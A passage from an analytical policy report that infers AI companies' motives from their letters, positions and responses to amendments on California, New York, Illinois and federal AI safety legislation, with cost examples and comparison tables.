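The change to the penalties greatly reduced the cost to developers of losing discretion. In the earlier example, a developer has a 10 percent chance of wanting to break its own safety plan and would gain $300 million by doing so. If its model cost $1 billion to train, a first breach would have brought a $100 million fine under the July text, so the duty to follow the plan would have cost the developer at most $10 million in expectation. After August, a breach that caused no harm and no imminent risk brought no fine, although a court could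 still order the developer to comply.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate approved the final version by 29 to 9, so opposition there had grown even though the bill had become milder. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In May he had said that the state had to respond when AI's inventors asked for regulation, but that overregulating could put California in a "perilous position".

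### What five letters objected to

The earliest of the main letters (SIIA, 2024) is dated 8 May and addresses the bill's 30 April text. It came from the Software and Information Industry Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and eight other groups. The Chamber's lobbyist signed for all ten, so this section counts the software industry and the Chamber as one source. Meta wrote to Wiener in June, before the July and August amendments.

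The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on 2 August about the July text. The Markup quoted Google's letter on 12 August, so that letter also predates the main amendments. OpenAI (2024) wrote on 21 August, two days after the amended text appeared, and was the only one of the five to address that text.

The table groups the opponents' objections by the explanations discussed in this report and adds a row for harm to California. It quotes a few words for each objection, and a dash means the quoted material contains no such objection. Meta's words come from GovTech, The Markup and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

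| Objection | Coalition and Chamber | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz | Google | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct cost | "high compliance costs" | – | "expensive outside counsel" | – | – |
| Lost discretion | "hamstringing businesses" | "unrealistic obligations" | "largely unfettered" (of the freedom at risk) | – | – |
| Precedent, or an agency's power to tighten | "ambitious purview" | – | "unchecked discretion" | – | – |
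| Liability | "significant liability risks" | "disproportionate obligations" | "massive penalties" | – | – |
| Reputation | – | – | – | – | – |
| Uncertainty | "significant regulatory uncertainty" | "standards that don't exist" | "troublingly vague" | – | "clarity and certainty" (of federal policy) |
| State or federal authority | "demand federal solutions" | – | "interferes with interstate commerce" | – | "patchwork of state laws" |
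| Harm to California | "hostile environment for innovation" | "deter AI innovation in California" | "pushes tech companies out of California" | "least favorable jurisdictions" | "leave the state" |

The Markup quotes only one phrase from Google's letter, so the dashes in Google's column are weak evidence that the letter left those objections out. Some of the sorting is also debatable. For example, Meta's complaint about "disproportionate obligations" is an objection to liability because it concerned responsibility for what other people do with Meta's models, but the same duties would also have limited how Meta releases those models.

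The only objection that all five share is that the bill would damage California, which would worry legislators more than any loss to the companies themselves. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving, because it applied to anyone doing business in California. He added that the industry had also threatened to leave over the state's 2018 privacy law and had not done so. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that the bill contained no such link to California and that courts presume state laws do not apply outside the state.

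No opponent objected that the bill could hurt a company's reputation, and a company could hardly tell a legislature that it feared embarrassment from its own safety tests. The coalition and Andreessen Horowitz came closest, worrying that reports to the state would expose confidential information. The bill's final text exempted the protocols and audit reports from California's public records law.

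The coalition's signatories included the Association of National Advertisers and the California Land Title Association. Few of their members can have planned to train a frontier model. This fits the earlier point that an association can add one more bill to its agenda at almost no cost. But the coalition's letter was detailed. For instance, the coalition asked how a developer could rule out dangerous abilities that might appear only after outside experts had modified the model, and proposed waiting until NIST, the federal standards agency, had finished its work on testing.

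### The Andreessen Horowitz letter

Andreessen Horowitz managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 companies developing AI but trained no covered models itself. It wrote mainly about the costs to startups.

Under the July text, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury what critical harms its model might reasonably cause, and how likely its protocol was to fail. The startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter claiming that developers could go to jail merely for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener answered that only a company that lied about its testing could face criminal charges. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury requires a wilful act, but pointed out that an officer would be swearing to a judgement rather than a fact. If the officer left out some unlikely disaster and it then happened, a prosecutor might call the omission a lie. Lawyers would therefore advise companies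 to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless.

This criticism is reasonable. Executives had more to fear from the certificate than shareholders did, as with any certificate of this kind. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

The firm also made a ratchet argument, objecting that the Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds from 2027 without any real limits. It compared them with American export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. The final text still let the Government Operations Agency reset the threshold number of operations, but it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

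The letter's evidence that startups would soon be covered was weaker. It stated that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and the three (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4) were not fine-tuned versions of covered models. The letter also noted that many startups had raised more than $100 million, but the bill counted only what a company spent on training a single model. The firm's complaint that the July text set no minimum cost for someone who modified a covered model was better founded, and the August amendments fixed the problem.

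The firm's broadest complaint was that SB 1047 regulated developers before they had released anything. Its letter said that American technology companies had been free to research and publish until a product reached the public, and that the bill "crosses that rubicon". This is closer to Volokh's kind of precedent argument than anything in the other four documents, because the firm objected to a new principle as well as to a particular duty. But the letter did not predict a specific later law or explain how SB 1047 would lead to one. The firm sensibly limited its claim of novelty to the technology industry, since medical devices already need approval before sale.

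No change to fines or thresholds could have answered this objection. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, published a joint letter in August that asked Newsom for a veto on similar grounds. Its signatories acknowledged that the bill's supporters had made amendments in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The disagreement is partly about timing, because Wiener wanted safety tests to prevent a catastrophe before it happened. Shavell's point that some harms are too large for anyone to pay for supports Wiener's position.

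### OpenAI and the case for federal law

OpenAI's letter was almost entirely about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. OpenAI argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. It accepted that states could legislate on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

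Wiener replied the same day that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He also cited support for the bill from a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defense.

His remark is slightly too strong. OpenAI did mention the safety protocols, the attorney general's power to enforce them and the new board. But it objected only to a state being in charge of them, and never argued that the duties were expensive, vague or harmful. It supported the intent behind some provisions, especially the focus on developing and deploying frontier models safely.

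OpenAI also named three federal bills it supported. One would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one would widen access to research computing, and one would pay for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or publish a plan, so supporting them doesn't show whether a company wanted binding federal rules.

Wiener often argued that the bill only required large developers to do the testing they had already promised. If so, it added almost no direct cost for a company that meant to keep its promises, but it took away the freedom to break them. Wiener said this openly in legislative hearings, telling colleagues that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what pressure they would face to make a profit. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026 under the same leadership, which shows that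 he was right to expect voluntary promises to change.

### Open-weight models

Meta had a reason to oppose the bill that most other frontier developers lacked. It publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and modify them, and by August 2024 people had downloaded them more than 300 million times. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, repair a failed safeguard and switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers.

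The final bill made some allowance for the difference, since its shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled. But the tests it required had to consider how other people might modify the model. Suppose two companies build equally capable models and both find that an expert could remove the safeguards for $50,000 and then get real help with a biological weapon. The company that keeps its weights secret can still sell access to its model, because customers don't get the weights they would need to remove the safeguards. The open-weight company may not be able to release its model in that form.

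So Meta stood to lose a way of doing business, which was worth far more than the cost of tests and auditors. In its letter, Meta complained that there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required, and that the bill would discourage one way small companies compete. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many startups build on open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. A rule that mostly affects Meta could therefore raise costs for thousands of companies it doesn't cover.

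Critics and supporters disagreed about how much responsibility the original developer should bear. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, compared the bill to blaming carmakers for accidents in cars that their owners had modified. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, thought AI companies should be treated like a carmaker whose seat belts fail. The August amendments took a middle position. According to Calvin, a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the culprit, and not if the culprit could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This would have protected Meta from many claims, but not from the one in the example, where its model did materially help.

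Restricting open-weight models could have helped OpenAI, which sells access to closed ones, so under the theory of raising rivals' costs it had some reason to support the bill. But OpenAI opposed it and told Wiener that the balance between open and closed models was best left to federal authorities. Perhaps OpenAI thought the advantage was small, or that the bill's drawbacks outweighed it.

People with less money at stake also defended open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that the bill needed improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, but Hugging Face is a company whose business depends on people sharing models. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, a coalition wrote that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. The coalition added that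 open models had been essential to research on AI safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

The research argument doesn't depend on anyone's profits. An academic who studies how a model represents dangerous knowledge needs its weights, and few universities could spend $100 million to train their own model. If the bill had stopped companies from publishing weights, it might have prevented some misuse while slowing the research that makes later models safer. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also worried about the bill's effect on open releases. In a letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the science of testing models was too immature for the bill's requirements. She represented part of Silicon Valley, but a professor with no industry ties could make the same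 objection.

Wiener replied to Meta that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". This was true, but it didn't answer the objection that some companies would stop publishing their weights for fear of being held responsible for what other people did with them.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The Markup reported that one of its conditions was that the state drop the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certificates, set up a system for accrediting auditors and issued safety guidance. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to this, and the August amendments removed the Division from the bill.

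The same amendments ended civil penalties for breaches that had not caused harm or an imminent risk. Calvin attributes that change to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement" but does not name the stakeholders. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though the company remained wary of how broadly the state might enforce it.

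Anthropic became cautiously favourable to the bill once the state had less power to direct or punish the company before a catastrophe, even though the attorney general could still have sued it after one. This suggests that Anthropic cared more about keeping its discretion than about avoiding liability. We would also expect this from a company that thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, since it would expect to pay little in damages but would bear the burden of supervision every year.

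In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic judged the bill as a whole, and a company can think a law benefits the public without thinking it benefits the company. Several provisions also changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered most to Anthropic.

### Inferring motives from letters

Outsiders explained the opposition to SB 1047 very differently. Gandhi, speaking for a co-sponsor, blamed fear of liability, and Aaronson thought many technology leaders saw the bill as a stalking horse. Banafa read Meta's letter as an attempt to avoid spending more time and money on testing, which is a direct cost. All three guesses fit at least some of the letters, because a letter that raises several objections doesn't show which one motivated its author.

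Some objections are so easy to make that we learn almost nothing from them about a company's motives. Suppose 90 percent of companies that sincerely want a single federal law would ask for one in a letter like OpenAI's, as would 80 percent of companies that expect Congress to do nothing. If we thought a company equally likely to be either kind before reading its letter, the letter should raise our estimate that it is sincere only from 50 to 53 percent.

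A statement is more informative if the company had a reason not to make it. Anthropic had a reason not to give a favourable verdict, since doing so made a veto harder to justify and the bill would have bound Anthropic too. OpenAI's silence about direct cost is also informative, because if compliance had been expensive, OpenAI could have said so without embarrassment, and legislators generally care what a rule costs. OpenAI most likely didn't mention the cost because it was small, although a company of its size may also have thought that complaining about audit fees would look petty.

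A company's silence tells us much less about its objections when the subject is embarrassing. The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers. Reports made under these protections could have seriously damaged the companies' reputations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He said SB 1047 would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The companies may have said little because they did not mind such reports, or because they minded very much but knew that arguing against whistleblowers would look bad.

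## How positions changed when state AI bills were amended

When a company's letter lists several objections to a bill, the letter doesn't show which one matters most, but the company's response to amendments may. If legislators remove a clause the company complained about but leave the paperwork about the same, and the company then stops opposing the bill, that clause may have been its main objection. State AI bills of 2025 and 2026 allow several such comparisons because legislators rewrote most of them after complaints from industry.

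### What an amendment can reveal

The $5 million campaign described earlier pays for itself only against a bill that would cost the company more than $50 million. Suppose a bill would cost it $57 million, with $2 million in direct costs, $30 million from a ban on risky releases and $25 million from a liability clause. Removing the ban would lower the total to $27 million, and removing the liability clause would lower it to $32 million, so either amendment would end the company's opposition. Whichever clause the legislature removes first will look like the real objection, and if it removes both at once, nobody can tell which one mattered.

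Positions also change for reasons unrelated to the bill's text. If the governor has all but promised to sign, the same $5 million might lower the bill's chance of passing by only 1 percentage point. The company would then fight only if it stood to lose more than $500 million, so it would drop its opposition to the $57 million bill even if the text stayed the same. A frightening incident can make opposition embarrassing. A company that expects the federal government to override a state law also has less to gain by fighting it.

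A company may also agree to keep quiet in return for an amendment, so its silence shows only that it can tolerate the amended bill. Praise for a bill that has already passed is even weaker evidence of support, because the company gives up almost nothing by offering it.

### California's second attempt

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was Senator Wiener's successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025), and to comply with the safety framework they publish (legislative digest in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It also protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty for noncompliance (Governor of California, 2025).

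SB 53 leaves out much of what made SB 1047 threatening, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the broad liability for harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that it also has no counterpart to SB 1047's annual audit.

OpenAI and Meta had fought SB 1047, but neither publicly opposed SB 53, according to the news article *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Anthropic, which had supported SB 1047 more cautiously, endorsed SB 53, according to *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, from the public broadcaster KQED. After the signing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the law would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if the state implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

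OpenAI and Meta stopped their public opposition even though the publishing duties largely survived, so those duties probably weren't what they had objected to in 2024. The release ban is a plausible reason for Meta's opposition, since it could have kept the company from publishing a model's weights. But the liability for harm was dropped at the same time, and it could also explain Meta's opposition, since the company had objected to being held responsible for other people's misuse of its models.

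OpenAI's position on SB 53 is harder to explain, because its 2024 letter objected almost entirely to a state being in charge of frontier safety, and SB 53 left the state in charge. Either OpenAI had other reasons for its opposition in 2024, or it had come to think that a state law could help bring about a federal one. The spokesperson's remark fits the second explanation, but a company might also say the same about a law it had failed to avoid.

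The precedent explanation also fits SB 53 poorly. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to it every year, which creates a regular occasion for stricter proposals. A developer that mainly feared stricter laws later should have disliked this clause, even though only the legislature can act on the recommendations.

The politics had also changed. Wiener appealed directly to the companies and based the bill on an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. According to The Hill, Newsom hinted at his support a week before he signed it. Opposition had a much better chance in 2024, when several prominent California Democrats in Congress were also criticising that year's bill.

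### New York's redline

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. That version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53, because it required detailed safety standards that reasonably reduced the risk of harm, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

In December Governor Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with a draft nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), which relied on people who had seen the document. The draft removed the ban, the detailed standards, the requirements for future foreign models, and a duty to report security incidents. It also weakened the duty to disclose catastrophic risks. However, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports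 that the deal she reached with the sponsors included incident reporting.

The bill also lost an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes this to months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. Axios doesn't mention audits in its list of Hochul's deletions, so the requirement may have been removed earlier.

Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would pass her changes separately. They were not legally required to do so, but according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, no legislature has ever broken such an agreement. Until the changes passed in the spring, companies that preferred her weaker version had a reason not to put the agreement at risk.

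Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores, publicly changed its position on the RAISE Act. In November 2025 its leaders called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race (Newsio, 2025). In December the group claimed in advertisements that the act would "crush jobs". By July 2026 its co-leader Josh Vlasto was citing the group's support for the act as proof that it didn't oppose state laws, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

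CNBC attributes the group's change of position to the amendments, which weakened the reporting requirements, reduced the penalties and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. The change fits an objection to state laws that differ from each other better than an objection to state regulation as such, because the amended RAISE Act is still a state law. Companies had been asking New York to copy SB 53, and a developer that already publishes a framework for California can probably reuse most of it.

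The saving on paperwork can't explain much of the earlier hostility, though, because Rinehart estimated that the paperwork was already cheap. The release ban could have cost a developer far more, as could the higher penalties if the developer expected to break the rules. Since all of these clauses changed together, we can't tell which one changed the group's position.

Vlasto was also defending his group against the charge that it opposed state laws. The RAISE Act had already become law by then, so the group gave up nothing by supporting it and looked moderate. President Trump had also signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the act. A company that took the order seriously would have expected to lose less from a New York law, whatever its terms.

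The group still campaigned against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the bill, according to CNBC. The clauses it disliked were already gone, so the campaign is more consistent with fear of later laws than with dislike of the law New York adopted.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois, by contrast, added requirements. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but it also requires an independent audit and stronger internal whistleblower procedures. It prevents local governments from regulating AI.

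From 2028, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own published standards. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fines match New York's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Trade groups complained about liability, standards and the effect on open-source work, among other things, according to Particle News, a news aggregator.

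Two frontier developers therefore backed a bill that cost more to follow than the laws it was based on. This is fairly good evidence that direct cost doesn't decide their positions. Their support also makes it unlikely that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because of that bill's audit requirement, unless OpenAI had changed its mind about audits since 2024.

An audit should also worry a company that wants the freedom to depart quietly from its own safety plan. OpenAI and Anthropic may not value that freedom much, or they may expect to keep it by writing looser plans. The bill also had a benefit for them, since one state law is easier to follow than a different ordinance in every city.

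Public concern had also grown. Brad Carson, who heads a group that supports stricter AI rules, told CNBC that he was seeing more bills as powerful models such as Mythos and Claude Fable drew attention to AI's risks. Anthropic makes both models, and it would have looked bad if it had fought an audit while its own products were causing alarm.

The trade groups' opposition is harder to attribute to the audit, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to hire an auditor. The groups may have been speaking for a few large members, or they may have worried that the requirement would spread. Their staff may also have wanted a fight over the bill.

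OpenAI had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have given it much more protection. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026. Under it, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A developer that had published those reports would therefore not have owed damages for critical harms caused by its carelessness. Tolomia credits the news of OpenAI's support to Wired. Fortune (2026) also describes the bill as OpenAI-backed, though experts told Fortune that it was unlikely to pass.

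We would expect a company that fears lawsuits to lobby for this combination of publishing duties and a broad safe harbour. But OpenAI also supported SB 315, and the trade groups' complaints about liability suggest that SB 315 contained no comparable protection. OpenAI apparently wanted protection from lawsuits but did not require it in every safety law it supported.

### The safe harbour that California removed

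California's SB 813 comes closest to directly testing how much the industry values a safe harbour. Its original version let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification gave a developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Senate staff called this "near total immunity" in an analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

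In May 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Injured people could overcome this presumption with evidence. An amendment in January 2026 removed the presumption too. The table shows which trade associations opposed the bill each time legislative staff listed positions.

| Date of list | Effect of certification or an audit in court | Trade associations opposed |
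| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet |
| January 2026 | No special protection | California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet |
| August 2026 | Evidence that a court can weigh | Business Software Alliance |

The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 no longer included a safe harbour. An audit that meets an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Failing to meet such a standard doesn't create liability by itself, and no company has to hire one of the new "independent verification organizations". This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had argued for in 2025. They thought that courts could already consider whether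 a company had followed good standards and that an automatic defence was unnecessary.

The three associations opposed the bill both with and without the safe harbour. That counts against the idea that a safe harbour would gain the industry's support, especially since certification was voluntary. A company that disliked the terms could have ignored the scheme and, at least formally, been no worse off.

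Their stated objections were mostly about uncertainty and control. The Chamber asked what "heightened care" and "significant harm" meant, and doubted that the attorney general had the expertise to approve certifiers. TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards bodies and complained that the scheme left out industry's perspective. But the protection had some value to them. After it was removed, TechNet objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives", in a letter quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

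A voluntary scheme can still create a risk of liability, because if most developers get an audit, a jury may wonder why the defendant didn't. The Business Software Alliance made this argument in August 2026, warning that the bill could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". An association that feared lawsuits could therefore still dislike a bill that offered protection from them, if it expected the protection to disappear, as it did, and the standards to stay.

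Between January and August, legislators also dropped a proposed state commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency, much as they had done with SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. The Chamber and TechNet were no longer on the August list of opponents. They may have objected mainly to the new regulator. But CalMatters' cumulative list still shows both as opposed, so they may not have sent another letter.

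Anthropic supported the final bill. OpenAI announced its support only hours before the signing, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. By then the Assembly had passed the bill 67 to 6 and the Senate had approved the final text 37 to 0. The researcher Jacob Coxon had also just left Anthropic, publicly warning of AI catastrophe. OpenAI could hardly have stopped the bill, and the news about Coxon gave it a good reason to be seen supporting an AI bill, so we can infer little from its endorsement about what it expected the law to cost.

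### A register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law will have to register with the state and follow rules on independence and record-keeping. The law doesn't require any developer to have an audit, so its direct cost to developers is close to zero, apart from any fees that auditors pass on.

Five trade associations opposed the bill anyway, including the Chamber, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance. The Alliance conceded that clear procedures might help with the audits the law already required for government systems. Its concern was AB 1018, a separate proposal to require audits of private companies' automated decision systems, and it objected to any legislation that would "create auditing regimes for private-sector AI systems".

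This is an unusually clear precedent argument, because the Alliance named the later law it feared. It also resembles Volokh's example of the town that can add face recognition cheaply once it has paid for the cameras, since a state with a working register of auditors can more easily require audits. Senate staff wrote that the register would help to identify reliable auditors if a future law required audits. The Alliance had little tactical reason to invent this worry, because raising it draws attention to how little AB 1405 does by itself.

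Anthropic also seems to expect these laws to lead to further requirements, and to support them for that reason. In its letter on SB 813, it called the bill a "simple but important step" and wrote that more work remained to ensure that developers have to put safeguards in place and let independent experts evaluate them. Since Anthropic wants evaluation to be compulsory, it has no reason to fear that the bill would set a precedent for it.

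Senate staff's list of AB 1405's supporters did not include Anthropic on 26 August but did on 27 August, after amendments on 25 August had relaxed the bill's independence rules for auditors. The earlier text barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The new text stops them from seeking such a job only during the audit. A developer that recruits from a small pool of safety experts might welcome that change, but the timing is weak evidence that it won Anthropic's support. The same amendments changed much else, and Anthropic's letter may simply have arrived between the two lists.

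### Comparing the cases

Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The failure of a low-cost bill can therefore be weak evidence of what companies want.

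The table rates how well each case supports the explanation beside it.

| Clause changed or added | Positions | Explanation favoured | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 keeps publishing duties but drops SB 1047's release ban, audit and broad liability | OpenAI and Meta stop opposing in public; Anthropic becomes a firm supporter | Lost discretion or liability, more than paperwork | Moderate against paperwork; weak between the other two |
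| RAISE Act loses its release ban and moves closer to SB 53, with lower penalties | Leading the Future goes from attacking the act to supporting it | Lost discretion, liability or differences between states | Weak, because everything changed together |
| RAISE Act is weaker, but its sponsor runs for Congress | Leading the Future still spends against Bores | Precedent | Moderate |
| SB 315 adds a compulsory annual audit | OpenAI and Anthropic support it; trade groups object | Direct cost does not decide developers' positions | Moderate |
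| SB 3444 offers a liability shield in return for publishing reports | OpenAI supports it | Liability | Moderate, though OpenAI also backed SB 315 |
| SB 813 loses its safe harbour | Three trade associations oppose it before and after | Uncertainty or loss of control, more than liability alone | Moderate |
| SB 813 loses its new commission | The same associations leave the list of opponents | Fear of a new regulator | Weak |
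| AB 1405 registers auditors without requiring audits | Five trade associations oppose it; Anthropic supports it | Precedent, for the associations | Fairly strong for the Business Software Alliance; weaker for the others |
| HB 286 requires disclosure | The White House opposes it and it dies | Politics | No evidence about companies' motives |

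## Federal pre-emption and political spending by AI firms

Companies that oppose state AI bills often say they object to having a different rule in each state. Congress could remove these differences by pre-empting state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. It could replace the state laws with a strict federal rule or with nothing, so the kind of pre-emption a company asks for is evidence of what it dislikes about them.

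### What a company that minds the differences should want

Suppose two companies each lose $11 million a year to state AI laws. The first loses $10 million because the laws differ and $1 million because of what they require. The second loses $1 million because they differ and $10 million because of what they require. The table shows each company's yearly loss, in millions of dollars, under four policies. (A federal floor is a law that overrides only weaker state laws.)

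| | Company that minds the differences | Company that minds the requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No federal law | 11 | 11 |
| A ban on state laws, with nothing in their place | 0 | 0 |
| One federal law as strict as the state laws, which it overrides | 1 | 10 |
| The same federal law as a floor, with states free to add to it | up to 11 | up to 11 |

Both companies would welcome the ban, so their support for it does little to distinguish them. Their response to the strict federal law is more useful, because that law saves the first company $10 million a year and the second only $1 million. The first company would gain just $1 million more from the ban than from the strict law, so it should settle for the strict law and spend little on holding out for the ban. Opposition to a floor doesn't help distinguish them, since a floor may benefit neither company.

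Rinehart's estimates of hours allow a rough calculation of the paperwork costs of a patchwork of state laws. At the top of his range, complying with one law like the RAISE Act for ten years would cost a developer about $1.7 million. If the developer started from scratch for each law, three such laws would cost about $5 million and fifty about $87 million. The true figures should be much lower as long as states copy each other, because developers can then reuse most of the work. The objection to a patchwork is therefore mainly about laws that other states haven't passed yet, which makes it hard to separate from fear of a precedent.

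### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explains that under the Senate's version, a state that refused the terms would lose access to $500 million in new federal broadband money, while a state that took any of that money would put its share of a $42.5 billion programme at risk. Congress had often replaced state laws with a national rule, as it did for trucking in 1994, but it had almost never overridden them without replacing them.

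Shortly before the vote, the bill's backers cut the ban to five years. The Senate still removed the ban from the bill on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1.

Earlier that year, companies had told the Trump administration what they wanted in its AI Action Plan. The table summarises their submissions as Obsolete reported them.

| | Request about state laws | Federal rule to replace them |
| --- | --- | --- |
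| OpenAI | Override them | A "purely voluntary" framework |
| Meta | Override those that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" | None quoted |
| Google | Override them | A "unified national framework" for frontier models, focused on national security |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Override state restrictions on model development | None quoted |
| TechNet | A moratorium on laws about frontier model development | National standards, at some later date |
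| Amazon | Complained of a patchwork but did not ask for pre-emption | None quoted |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Did not mention pre-emption | None quoted |

OpenAI's request fits the second company in the example better than the first, because a voluntary framework would have made the rules uniform by making them optional for every developer. TechNet's request would have had a similar effect, since the moratorium would have lasted until Congress agreed on standards. Google's request could have meant either a strict rule or a weak one.

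TechNet's position can't be attributed to all its members, since they include Anthropic, which didn't ask for pre-emption. Meta went further than writing a letter, though indirectly. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the moratorium.

The submissions also reflect what companies thought they could get. That March, Axios (2025) noted that the leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China. A company that would have accepted binding federal rules may have seen no point in asking this administration for them.

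### The executive order

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

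Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the tech industry welcomed the order. But the order could not give companies a single national rule, because it could remove state laws only one at a time, and only if the courts agreed. Until then, companies would not know which laws would last. A company that wanted uniformity and certainty therefore had less reason to welcome the order than one that wanted weaker requirements.

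Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The change weakened the requirements companies face in Colorado but did not reduce the number of state AI laws they must follow.

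### Two federal bills with real duties

The best test so far began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI, while still letting them regulate how people use it. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a licensed auditor every six months. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

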